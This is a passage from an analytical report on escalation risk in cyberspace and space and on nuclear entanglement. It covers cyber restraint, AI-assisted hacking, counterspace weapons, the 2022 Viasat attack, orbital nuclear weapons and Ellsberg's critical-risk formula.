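Later events fit the same pattern. Although NotPetya was costly, the United States and its allies responded by blaming Russia and imposing sanctions. When hackers working for Iran shut down Albanian government services in 2022, Albania broke off diplomatic relations. Its prime minister said the government had considered invoking NATO's mutual-defence clause but decided against it. Lohn cites other scholars' summary that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace "but not yet out of it".

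Erica Lonergan (formerly published as Erica Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan have the most developed explanation for restraint. Their 2019 article gives four reasons: a state may have no suitable cyber weapon ready, the effects are uncertain and usually limited, using the weapon can reveal the flaw it exploits or lose the state a source of intelligence, and the harm rarely seems to justify responding with force. Their book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) adds that secrecy makes it easier for both governments to ignore an incident, and that a limited cyber operation can signal a wish to avoid something worse.

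### How people judge cyberattacks

Public opinion may also hold leaders back. For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran survey experiments that asked Americans which responses they would support after a hypothetical attack on the United States. The researchers varied whether the attacker used hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons, to compare reactions to attacks with similar effects.

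Participants were less willing to back retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they considered it as harmful as an attack by other means. The amount of damage can't explain the difference, so it must come from how people regard hacking itself. Kreps and Schneider conclude that using cyber means creates its own threshold, the firebreak that Farrell and Glaser expected to emerge. Schneider had also seen experienced officials reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force in war games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016.

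An earlier experiment suggests that this reluctance weakens when a cyberattack kills people. Kreps and Debak Das (2017), in *Warring from the Virtual to the Real*, varied the consequences of an attack and found that Americans were far more likely to support retaliatory air strikes when it killed Americans than when it caused only economic damage. Agreement between the political parties about who was responsible also increased support for retaliation, but by less.

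The two results are compatible because people can react less strongly to a cyberattack than to a bombing that does the same harm, and still be much angrier about deaths than about financial losses. The firebreak has held partly because cyberattacks have directly killed few people, if any. Surveys can't show how strong it would be after a real disaster, with pictures of the victims on television and politicians calling for revenge. The surveys also sampled Americans, and leaders in Beijing, Moscow or Tehran may see cyberattacks differently.

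### When states have used force

Neither of the two known cases of bombing in response to a cyberattack is clear-cut. In one, on 5 May 2019, Israel announced that it had stopped a cyberattack by Hamas and then bombed the building in Gaza where the hackers worked. Israel and armed groups in Gaza were already exchanging hundreds of rockets and air strikes that weekend in a battle that had started for other reasons, and the building was one of many targets. A ceasefire followed the next day. Since the cyberattack had already failed, Israel did not need to bomb the building to stop it, though it may have wanted to prevent others.

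The American drone strike of August 2015 killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker working for the Islamic State in Syria. He had also recruited for the group and encouraged attacks in the United States, which was already bombing the Islamic State. In both cases the government was already at war and treated enemy hackers like other enemy fighters, so it did not have to decide whether to start a war over a cyberattack.

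Israel's long cyber campaign against Iran is a better test, because the two states were not openly at war for most of it and some of the attacks were severe. According to Bahrami and colleagues, Israeli operations shut down Iran's railways in July 2021 and about 80 per cent of its petrol stations that October. In June 2022 an attack on a steel mill in Khuzestan spilled molten metal and started a fire. In December 2023 hackers again disabled petrol stations, this time about 70 per cent of them, although Iran had had two years to protect them. Iran did not go to war over any of these attacks.

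The attackers seem to have limited the harm deliberately. At the steel mill, they watched the security cameras and acted only once the floor was clear. In the first petrol attack, they spared some stations and warned the emergency services. These precautions fit the idea that deaths most affect how a victim responds. They also make Iran's restraint weak evidence of how it would have reacted to an attack that killed dozens of workers.

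Open war between Israel and Iran began with air strikes in June 2025. Four days later a cyberattack reportedly erased data at Bank Sepah, which serves Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the next day hackers destroyed $90 million held at an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. The 2026 war also began with American and Israeli strikes, rather than with the cyber operations that took place during the fighting. Once two states are bombing each other, a cyberattack has little room to raise the level of violence, so these wars can't settle how a severe cyberattack would affect states still at peace. The American raid on Venezuela in January 2026 has the same limitation. Caracas briefly lost power as the troops arrived, but the United States had already decided to use force.

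### Whether AI removes the reasons for restraint

Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI is giving cyberattacks effects comparable to those of physical weapons. They start with what the scholar Lennart Maschmeyer calls the "subversive trilemma". Hackers want to act fast, do serious damage and keep control of the result, but improving one of these usually makes the others worse. A rushed operation is more likely to fail or spread, and a very destructive one takes longer to prepare. Bahrami and colleagues think this trade-off comes from human limits, which automation can relax. They leave open whether AI removes the trade-off or only makes it less severe.

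They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose attackers disable ten hospitals' computer systems a day. If engineers can restore twelve a day, disruption stays short. If they can restore only eight, two more hospitals go offline each day, and after a month 60 are down, even though every attack is reversible. An automated campaign that stays ahead of repairs for long enough could hurt a country as badly as some bombing campaigns. But AI can speed up repairs too, and the argument depends on the ratio between the two speeds, which nobody has yet measured in wartime.

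The evidence is strongest on speed. Zero Energy shows that a model can get into a well-designed network quickly and cheaply. It does not show that the model could do lasting damage there, or stay hidden and under control while people tried to remove it. Israel's operations caused serious damage at chosen moments, but most took place before AI agents could hack well. Bahrami and colleagues infer that Israel needs AI to keep its access to so many Iranian networks, but the Israeli language model they cite is for processing intelligence and is not evidence that AI maintained the access. They acknowledge that no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic cyber campaign is publicly known.

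AI affects the Lonergans' reasons for restraint unevenly, and some of its effects would make retaliation outside cyberspace less likely.

| Reason for restraint | What AI does to it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable cyber weapon is ready | Weakens it, by finding ways in faster | More retaliation by hacking, and less need for bombs |
| Effects are uncertain and limited | Weakens it in part, by allowing many attacks at once | A greater chance of an attack severe enough to provoke force |
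| Using a weapon reveals a flaw | Weakens it, because another flaw is easier to find | Less hesitation about attacking |
| The harm rarely seems to justify force | Leaves it in place until an attack kills people | Restraint that could end suddenly |

If AI makes an equivalent cyberattack available within days, as in the first row, a government under pressure to respond no longer has to turn to sanctions or air strikes.

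AI could also help states use cyber weapons to warn an adversary, which the weapons' secrecy has so far prevented. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that a state whose AI keeps finding new flaws could reveal one and still credibly threaten to use others. The threat might deter a rival, or it might lead the rival to strike first, especially if the rival expected the attack to come at the start of a war. Faster repairs add to this danger because they strengthen the temptation, which Healey and Jervis describe, to use a flaw before it is fixed.

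In a 2023 study, the political scientist Katagiri judged that AI was unlikely to become a major cause of war across domains in the near future. Katagiri thought it could still affect the risk by shifting the balance of cyber and military power between states in peacetime, or through flaws in AI programs that draw states into disputes none of them wanted. Generous and colleagues are more worried, and say that AI-enabled activity short of war could turn a minor crisis into a major conflict without the usual stages in between.

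Katagiri's forecast has held up so far. By early December 2026 no known cyberattack, with or without AI, had started a war. When AI was found to have helped hackers into American intelligence networks, the discovery led to a call in Congress to rebuild the country's depleted civilian cyber defence agency. But Katagiri wrote before a model could break into a hardened network for $168. Three years without such a war are weaker support for the forecast than they seem, because for most of that time AI could not do what Bahrami and colleagues now fear.

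On present evidence, AI has clearly increased the number of intrusions, and governments still respond to them mainly as they respond to spying. Severe attacks are becoming technically easier, but the political reasons for restraint mostly remain. States still want to avoid war, and their publics still judge hacking less harshly than bombing. Those reasons are likely to hold for theft and brief disruption, but they are much less certain to hold if an automated attack on a power grid or hospital system kills people during a crisis, when the victim already suspects that missiles will follow.

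## AI, satellites and weapons in orbit

A government would rely on satellites to detect a missile attack, and its armed forces would use other satellites to find targets for retaliation. AI makes satellites more useful in war by searching their images and signals faster than people can. It also helps operators work out what other countries' satellites are doing. Software already steers some satellites without waiting for a human command.

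### What AI adds to satellites

Armies use navigation satellites to guide missiles and communications satellites to relay orders and video. Other satellites photograph the ground, pick up radio and radar signals, or detect the heat of a missile launch. Ukraine has little space capability of its own but has benefited greatly from satellites owned by others. *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space* (Raju, 2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how Ukrainian drones send video to artillery crews through Starlink, the satellite communications network of the American company SpaceX. The crews see the target in real time and aim more accurately. Ukrainian forces also use satellite images to spot Russian units massing and to check whether a strike hit.

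Before a satellite image can be used for targeting, someone has to find the target in it. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to do this with software, first in drone video and later also in satellite images. The software learns from labelled examples what a tank or a missile launcher looks like from above, marks likely ones in new images and can compare them with intercepted signals.

Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 45 minutes. A satellite photographs it 15 minutes after it stops, and a missile takes 20 minutes to reach it. If analysts need an hour to find the launcher in the picture, the strike comes 50 minutes too late. If software needs two minutes, the missile arrives with eight minutes to spare. Faster analysis therefore gives the launcher's owner a strong reason to blind a satellite it could otherwise ignore. A 15-minute wait for the photograph is realistic.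 The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reports that a Chinese state company plans 300 low-flying satellites by 2030 that could respond to a request within 10 to 15 minutes (cited in Karabashian, 2026, *DIA’s Challenges to Security in Space 2026*). General Stephen Whiting of US Space Command has warned the Senate about China's "space-enabled kill chains", a kill chain being the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

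Satellites were attractive targets before AI could do much of this work. Russia threatened Western satellites at a United Nations meeting in September 2022, when Starlink was valuable to Ukraine mainly for communications. According to Karabashian, whose company sells satellite services, the US Defense Intelligence Agency says Russia has declared American commercial satellites and terminals legitimate military targets. AI strengthens an existing motive, but nobody has shown by how much.

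AI can also help armed forces cope with the loss of a satellite. A drone that recognises its target by camera can finish its attack even after jamming cuts off its satellite navigation. Software can combine pictures from drones, aircraft and many small satellites, so that no single source is essential. When an army uses hundreds of satellites, destroying one achieves little, so an enemy has more reason to seek an attack that affects many at once, such as jamming a region, hacking the network that controls them or, at the extreme, detonating a nuclear weapon among them.

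Private ownership makes it harder to predict who will be able to use a satellite, and it can let a business owner make decisions about escalation that governments usually make. In September 2023 SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, said the company had refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war and conflict escalation".

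### Kinds of counterspace weapon

A counterspace weapon can attack a satellite, the ground stations that control it or the radio links between them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency places these weapons on a scale from temporary interference to permanent destruction. The risk of escalation also depends on how much debris a weapon creates and how easily the victim can identify the attacker.

| Weapon | Can the victim recover? | Debris | Identifying the attacker | Use against other states |
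|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and spoofing | Yes, once the false or blocking signal stops | None | Possible if the victim can locate the transmitter | Common |
| Cyberattack | Usually, after repairs | None, unless it makes a satellite collide or break up | Often slow | Several known cases |
| Laser | Yes from dazzling, no from a burnt sensor | Little or none | Difficult if the damage looks like a fault | None confirmed in public |
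| Approach by another satellite | Depends on what it does | None from jamming at close range, a great deal from ramming | Owner usually known, purpose often unclear | Many approaches, no known attack |
| Missile fired from the ground | No | Often thousands of fragments | Fairly quick, because sensors can see the launch | None |
| Nuclear explosion in orbit | No | Dead satellites that later collide, plus lasting radiation | Probably quick | None |

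States use reversible weapons far more than destructive ones. Jamming drowns out a satellite's signal, while spoofing imitates it so that a receiver calculates the wrong position or time. Interference that experts attribute to Russia closed some civilian air routes to Estonia in 2024, and Finland, Norway, Poland and Sweden reported similar trouble. Secure World Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026) records a large increase in jamming in Iran, along with spoofing of Starlink. During the 2026 war, the United States and Iran acted against each other's space capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *DIA Reports U.S. and Iran Took Offensive Space Actions* (2026). They were already bombing each other, so this is weak evidence of how either would react to the same actions in peacetime.

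Lasers are harder to place on the scale, because the same laser can briefly dazzle a camera or ruin it, depending on its power. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-backed Global Times, repeats the DIA's claim that China already has several ground-based lasers able to disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit. It also quotes a Chinese military analyst who likens the American complaint to a thief crying "stop thief". Lasers and other directed-energy weapons based in orbit are still a forecast. *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites* (Altman, 2026) reports the DIA's view that China could use them by the end of the decade.

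Missiles that destroy satellites have existed for decades. China, India, Russia and the United States have all tested them, but only on their own satellites. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, China hit an old weather satellite in 2007, later turned the weapon into an operational system, and probably wants missiles that can reach satellites 36,000 km up. Debris from these strikes also endangers the attacker. Russia's test in November 2021 threatened the International Space Station while Russian astronauts were on board.

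Raju points out that no state has ever physically struck another state's satellite, although several could have. This is a substantial record of restraint, but the leading space powers, which had the most to gain from attacking each other's satellites, did not fight one another directly during that period.

### The attack on Viasat

The best-documented attack on a satellite network took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. It targeted KA-SAT, a network owned by the American company Viasat that provides internet access across Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains how the attack worked.

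The attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, then moved through the network to the part that managed customers' modems. At about 03:02 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic, which knocked other users offline. As engineers disconnected those modems, others took their place. At about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe began to drop out, and within 45 minutes tens of thousands were offline. The attackers had sent them ordinary management commands that overwrote essential data in their memory.

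The satellite was unharmed. Engineers largely stabilised the network within hours, but many customers could not reconnect. By the end of March, Viasat had sent out nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The outage affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept producing power.

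The military effect is less certain. Viasat says the attack did not reach the government customers whose service it managed directly, while Raju includes the Ukrainian military among the users affected. Both can be right, because Viasat sold most of its service through distributors and did not always know the final customer. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Reuters headline in which a Ukrainian official later spoke of a "huge loss in communications". Any loss was brief, because Starlink terminals began to arrive within days.

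EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident*, from a European database of cyberattacks, reports that a security company found similarities between the malware and an earlier program widely attributed to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. On 10 May, almost eleven weeks after the attack, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States publicly blamed Russia.

No government used force in response, even though people in several NATO countries had lost their connections. Viasat repaired its network and blocked further attempts to interfere with it. Governments usually don't respond to cyberattacks with force, but in this case the response to the hacking is hard to separate from the response to the invasion. Western governments were already imposing sanctions on Russia and arming Ukraine, and another statement about the cyberattack could add little to those measures.

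### SIPRI's parameters for escalation risk

Raju proposes judging the risk from an attack on a space system by the attack's target, the capability used, its effects and its consequences. The target matters because states depend on some satellites much more than on others, and an attack on one that serves nuclear forces would be especially dangerous. An attack on a ground station may also seem more serious than an attack in orbit, because the station is on a country's territory.

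Raju uses "capability" to mean the weapon itself. A physical strike on another country's satellite would be alarming partly because it has never happened, so nobody knows how the victim would respond. Jamming, hacking and dazzling look milder, but their effects may also be alarming. A commander whose communications fail during a battle doesn't know whether they will return in ten minutes or a week, and may act as though they are gone for good. Raju uses "consequences" to mean harm to civilians and the environment. For example, power grids increasingly take precise timing from navigation satellites, so an attack meant for an army's receivers could contribute to a blackout.

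The Viasat attack scores low on most of these. It used a familiar kind of weapon against a commercial service, did damage that the company could repair, and caused no known deaths. Its spread across borders was its most escalatory feature.

The assessment also depends on intent. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. If it had been deliberate, this would have been a very serious attack. Because it was an accident, Canada responded by cleaning up the debris, which took years, and accepting compensation from the Soviet Union.

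Raju's framework is broader than Manzo's test of real-world effects, and it allows for the special reaction to certain weapons that Farrell and Glaser thought a pure effects test would miss. But it doesn't say how much weight each parameter should get, so two governments could assess an attack identically on every parameter and still disagree about whether jamming a valuable satellite is worse than destroying a minor one. Raju says the likelihood of escalation depends on context, so the parameters are more useful as a list of things to discuss before a crisis than as a way to predict one.

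### Tracking, steering and close approaches

More than 13,000 satellites now operate in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. That makes about 84 million possible pairs, far too many for people to check for collisions, so computers predict each orbit from radar and telescope observations and identify pairs that will pass too close to each other.

The predictions go out of date when a satellite manoeuvres, even slightly. If one in low orbit speeds up by one centimetre per second, it rises a little, takes longer to complete each orbit, and is about 2.6 km behind its predicted position a day later. Machine learning can help by recognising small manoeuvres in noisy observations and by matching a satellite that has moved with its earlier track.

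Some systems also try to identify a satellite's purpose. In 2024 the American company Slingshot Aerospace announced Agatha, a system it had developed for DARPA. Agatha learns how the satellites in a large constellation normally behave and flags any that behave differently. A flagged satellite could be a spy satellite or weapon hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones, or it could just have a faulty thruster.

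AI has little data on satellite attacks to learn from. Slingshot trained Agatha on simulated constellations, and no satellite is known to have attacked another country's, so there are no real examples of the preparations. A state planning an attack could also make its satellite behave like a harmless one. AI is therefore better suited to detecting that a satellite has moved than to explaining why.

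Inspection and attack look much the same until late in an approach. A satellite may come close to another to photograph it, listen to its signals, refuel it, jam it or ram it. If it is 50 km away and closing at 10 metres per second, the other satellite's operators have about 83 minutes to work out its purpose. Raju warns that an unannounced and unexplained approach to a satellite that a rival uses for nuclear command may lead the rival to believe its nuclear forces are under threat.

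Announcing the approach removes much of this danger. The Secure World Foundation records that Britain and France have each carried out cooperative approaches with the United States. Russia's Luch satellite, by contrast, spent years moving from one communications satellite to another in high orbit. In 2018 France accused Russia of using a Luch satellite to try to eavesdrop on a French-Italian military satellite the year before. France did not retaliate against the Russian satellite and the incident did not escalate, but it helped justify France's 2019 decision to develop lasers and patrol satellites to protect its own satellites.

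Automatic steering can make the intent behind a satellite's movements harder to judge. Starlink satellites use onboard software to avoid predicted collisions. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station, with astronauts on board, had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites that year. In the second case, China said, the satellite was manoeuvring continuously and its strategy was unknown. The United States answered that it had seen no significant risk of collision. There is no evidence that the software caused either encounter, but the complaint shows how hard it can be to interpret another operator's manoeuvres. If software on board chose the manoeuvre, a Chinese controller who telephones an American counterpart to ask about it may find that nobody planned it. If both satellites steer themselves, each may also move into the other's new path.

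Operators could reduce the problem by publishing the rules their software follows. Military operators have a reason not to, since an enemy who knows how a satellite dodges can exploit that knowledge.

### The American acknowledgement of September 2026

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, told a conference near Washington that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons". He said they could defend American forces against hostile action. ABC News' *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026) calls this the first public acknowledgement of a capability people had long assumed existed. A Space Force spokesperson added that commanders could use the weapons for offence as well as defence.

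Meink did not say what the weapons are, how many there are, or when the United States put them in orbit. When asked, he said that the phrase "was very well thought out" and that he would only repeat it (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation guessed that he meant jammers, which create no debris and which Russia and China are also thought to have. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but not other weapons, so orbiting jammers or lasers would not violate it.

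The next day, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space and "uphold global strategic stability with concrete actions", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026) quotes a Global Times article in which the analyst Song Zhongping said other countries "may be forced to respond".

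Russia's foreign ministry accused Washington of ignoring the catastrophic consequences of a war in orbit. Its spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, also called the charge that Moscow was developing anti-satellite weapons "absurd", according to The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026). This is not credible as a general denial, because Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2021. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said space should be free of all weapons, according to the newspaper Izvestia. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Washington had not notified Moscow but that the news was no surprise, according to the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty.

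The Space Force said that openness strengthens deterrence and prevents miscalculation. This has some merit, because a weapon nobody knows about can't deter anyone. But Meink revealed only that the weapons exist. A Chinese or Russian officer who watches an American satellite come close now has official confirmation that some American satellites are armed, but no way to tell which. If the weapons are jammers, fuller disclosure might have been more reassuring, though it might also have helped an enemy counter them.

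Samson worries that China and Russia will use the announcement to justify their own weapons. She told Smith that the United States "stands to lose the most" from fighting in space because it depends on satellites the most. But China and Russia had anti-satellite programmes well before the announcement, so a later build-up would be weak evidence that the announcement had caused it.

### Interceptors and data centres in orbit

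Space-based missile defence is further off than the weapons Meink acknowledged. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is meant to include interceptors in orbit that would hit enemy missiles soon after launch. Meink said the programme had gone from first contract to "flight-ready hardware in less than one year". That is quick, but it is still far from a working defence. A defence needs a large number of interceptors to keep a few within reach of any launch site, because each one in low orbit spends most of its time out of range.

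Such interceptors could worry a rival even if they never stopped a missile. Raju notes that ground-based missile defences and anti-satellite missiles use overlapping technology, and the same is likely true in orbit. A satellite follows a more predictable path than a missile that is still accelerating, so a weapon able to hit the missile could probably hit the satellite.

Data centres in orbit are also mostly plans. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google announced that month that it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. An orbital data centre that matched the 115 megawatts of the three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit would need about 280,000 square metres of solar panels, or roughly 40 football pitches, if the panels turned 30 per cent of the sunlight into electricity.

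Computers in orbit would be out of range of the drones that damaged data centres in the Gulf and Russia, but they would be exposed to every weapon in the table above. An attack on them would kill nobody directly and would not hit the owner's territory, so it might be easier to order. Debris from a physical attack would threaten other countries' satellites, including the attacker's, so jamming or hacking would be more likely.

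### The reported Russian nuclear weapon

The most destructive weapon in the table would be a Russian satellite carrying a nuclear bomb. The White House said in February 2024 that Russia was developing a weapon to attack satellites, and unnamed officials described it as nuclear-capable. Russia denied this. It then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty ban on such weapons, according to NTI's *A Conflict in Space Could Go Nuclear. It Doesn’t Have To*. In October 2026 the DIA repeated the American claim. David (2026), in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, quotes the agency's warning that the weapon could disable or degrade "thousands of satellites".

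On 23 November 2026 German media reported Western intelligence warnings that Russia had kept a complete nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, near Moscow for several years and could launch it within 60 days. The warnings dated from early November, so that period runs to early January 2027. Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, points out that the reports do not preserve the original wording about probability. They say that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services "assume" it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. These claims differ, and a reader can't tell which one the analysts made or how confident they were.

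Russia's embassy in Berlin dismissed the reports as baseless propaganda, according to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026). German officials would not confirm them, although the head of Germany's Space Command had spoken in June of a suspicion that Russia was working on such a weapon. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* that the evidence was "extremely thin". He also said the United States had eventually conceded that there was nothing nuclear on Cosmos 2553, a Russian satellite that reports had linked to the programme. A later satellite could still carry a weapon, but the public has to take the claim that Russia is developing one largely on trust.

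A nuclear explosion in orbit would first damage satellites within its line of sight with a burst of X-rays. It would also release electrons that the Earth's magnetic field traps in a belt, and satellites would absorb more radiation each time they passed through it. Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026) modelled a one-megaton explosion 500 km above the South Atlantic in *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*. In their central case, about 98 per cent of the satellites in the model failed within a week. When they assumed that satellites could tolerate three times as much radiation, about 97 per cent still failed within two weeks. Disabled satellites can't steer, and the model produced about 20 collisions in two years. Replacement satellites could face radiation and debris for years.

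Such a weapon would be a crude way to attack a large constellation like Starlink, whose thousands of satellites Russia could not hope to shoot down one at a time. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) argues that Moscow has long included destroying American satellites in its plans for nuclear war. But the explosion would also disable Russia's own satellites in low orbit and those of China, whose support Russia needs. This gives Russia a strong reason not to use the weapon and makes the threat less credible in anything short of a desperate war.

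Podvig doubts that Russia would need to keep a bomb in orbit, because a ground-launched missile could carry one there when needed. An orbiting bomb would be easier for an enemy to watch and attack. Paul Dean of NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, thinks the bomb's owner would therefore be under pressure to use it early in a conflict, before the other side could destroy it. To attack it, the other side would have to be sure which satellite carried it, and would be relying on the same kind of intelligence that experts now dispute.

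## How cyber and space attacks can raise the risk of nuclear war

Some of the equipment that armed forces use in conventional war also protects their country against nuclear attack. The satellites that would warn American leaders of a nuclear missile launch, for example, also alert defences against conventional missiles. An enemy may attack the satellites to get past those defences, and American leaders may then think a nuclear strike is coming.

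### How entanglement leads to escalation

Acton (2018) explains in *Escalation Through Entanglement* how a conventional attack on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces could lead to nuclear war. Imagine that China and the United States are fighting a conventional war in the western Pacific. American defences are intercepting too many of China's conventional missiles, so China attacks US early-warning satellites to let more of them through, with no intention of using nuclear weapons. Officials in Washington see that they may no longer be able to detect a nuclear launch, and they can't tell China's purpose from the damage. They may mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, an error Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

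The American response could make matters worse. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) suggests that the United States might destroy the weapons that threatened its satellites, perhaps by striking deeper inside China than before, or might threaten to use nuclear weapons.

American leaders might also feel that time was running out. The United States openly plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting others in flight. It needs good sensors and communications to find mobile missiles, so each attack on those systems makes the plan less workable. Leaders might act early, while they still had the option, in what Acton calls the "damage-limitation window". Acton doubts that the United States could disarm Russia or China, but thinks political leaders might not realise how poorly the plan would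 work.

Russia and China's more basic fear is lostheir ability to retaliate. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space and could help Russia attack satellites. If the United States bombed a radar to protect its satellites, Moscow might take this as the start of an attempt to disarm it. It could respond by sending mobile missiles out of their bases or preparing others to launch at very short notice. Acton and colleagues warn that the United States could mistake such precautions for preparations to strike first.

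Barry Posen (1982) described a similar danger in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, arguing that nuclear use could be "the unintended consequence of a decision to fight a conventional war". The article examined NATO's northern flank, where Western navies hunting Soviet attack submarines would also have endangered the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. Acton extends the argument to satellites and radars far from the fighting, and to countries that, like the United States, do not expect to lose their whole arsenal.

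Weapons, like sensors, can be entangled. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American crew that thought it was destroying a conventional launcher might destroy a nuclear one. Underwater drones may add to the problem Posen described, because a navy may use them more aggressively near an enemy's submarines when it has no crew at risk.

Malware meant for conventional forces could also spread by accident into nuclear systems, as Acton pointed out in 2020. A government that thinks hackers could enter these systems unnoticed may suspect an attack even when there is no sign of one. If an ageing command computer fails during a crisis, its operators may blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. A false alarm about malware may last much longer than one about missiles, which ends when no missiles arrive.

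The harm an attack does depends on the design of the network. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, expects inadvertent nuclear use to be most likely where conventional and nuclear forces share a few large hubs. An enemy fighting a conventional war has good reason to attack such a hub, and losing the hub would badly weaken the nuclear forces that depend on it. AI encourages countries to build these hubs. Armed forces now have so many sensors, and software so good at filling gaps, that losing one satellite matters less than it once did. But the data increasingly goes to a few processing centres that serve both conventional and nuclear users. Separate networks spread over many small sites would be safest, but they are also the most expensive and least efficient.

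Some analysts think entanglement can prevent war. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that states have attacked systems able to carry nuclear weapons without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that leaders may leave such systems alone because attacking them is too risky. Acton and colleagues think China might refuse to separate its nuclear and conventional forces partly because mixing them deters American attacks on its conventional missiles. But this deterrence works only if the attacker knows that a target is shared, so it offers little protection against an attacker who misidentifies a launcher or whose malware spreads.

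### A condition for crisis stability

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out how much a government would have to fear an attack before a nuclear first strike looked better than waiting. The version below simplifies his formula from *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960).

Let q be the chance, as the government sees it, that its enemy will strike if it waits. Let S be the loss it would suffer from being struck first, and F the loss it would suffer if it struck first, mainly from the enemy's retaliation. Suppose that avoiding nuclear war costs nothing. Waiting then has an expected loss of q × S, and striking first has a loss of F, so striking first looks better when

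q > F/S

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If S is 100 and F is 80, the government must think an attack more than 80 per cent likely before it prefers to strike. If F falls to 50, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. If F is as large as S, even a government certain of being attacked gains nothing by striking first. Missiles on submarines help to make F that large, because they would survive a first strike and could do great damage in retaliation.

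| Situation (invented numbers) | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| The government can destroy more of its enemy's weapons | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| The enemy can destroy more of the government's weapons | 80 | 125 | 0.64 |
| As at the start, but waiting costs 30 even without a nuclear attack | 80 | 100 | 0.71 |

An attack on a radar, or an intrusion into a command network, mainly raises q by making a nuclear strike seem more likely. A better way of finding the enemy's missiles lowers F for the country that has it, because fewer missiles would survive to retaliate. It also raises S for the enemy, which would lose more of its forces if it were struck first. Both countries' thresholds therefore fall, although only one has a new capability. An alarm that raised q to 0.6 would justify a strike in the second row of the table but not in the first.

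Ellsberg applied this reasoning to a plan to put American missiles at exposed sites in Europe. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, because the Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack. But they would do great damage if the United States fired first. The Soviet Union would therefore need less evidence of a coming attack before it preferred to strike.

The value of q can also rise without any new attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how each side's fear might increase the other's. False information could start this process. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought without using nuclear weapons. Wan reports that during the fighting, mainstream media in both countries broadcast AI-generated stories about successful strikes on strategic targets.

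The last row of the table shows that a conventional war can lower the threshold, because a government that is losing has less to preserve by holding back. If it expects to lose 30 by waiting, even without a nuclear attack, the threshold becomes (F − 30)/(S − 30).

The condition allows a government only two choices, an all-out strike or waiting, when it could also negotiate, disperse its forces or make threats. Acton thinks a state afraid of losing its weapons would be more likely to use a few of them to terrify its enemy into stopping than to attempt a disarming strike. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) describes games that remain completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. No government can measure q, and Ellsberg considered the framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

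### Whether AI could make nuclear forces easier to destroy

AI could lower F by helping a country find its enemy's nuclear weapons or intercept those that survive a first strike. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an attacker would need to do several hard things at once: stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines within minutes of one another, and destroy its mobile launchers.

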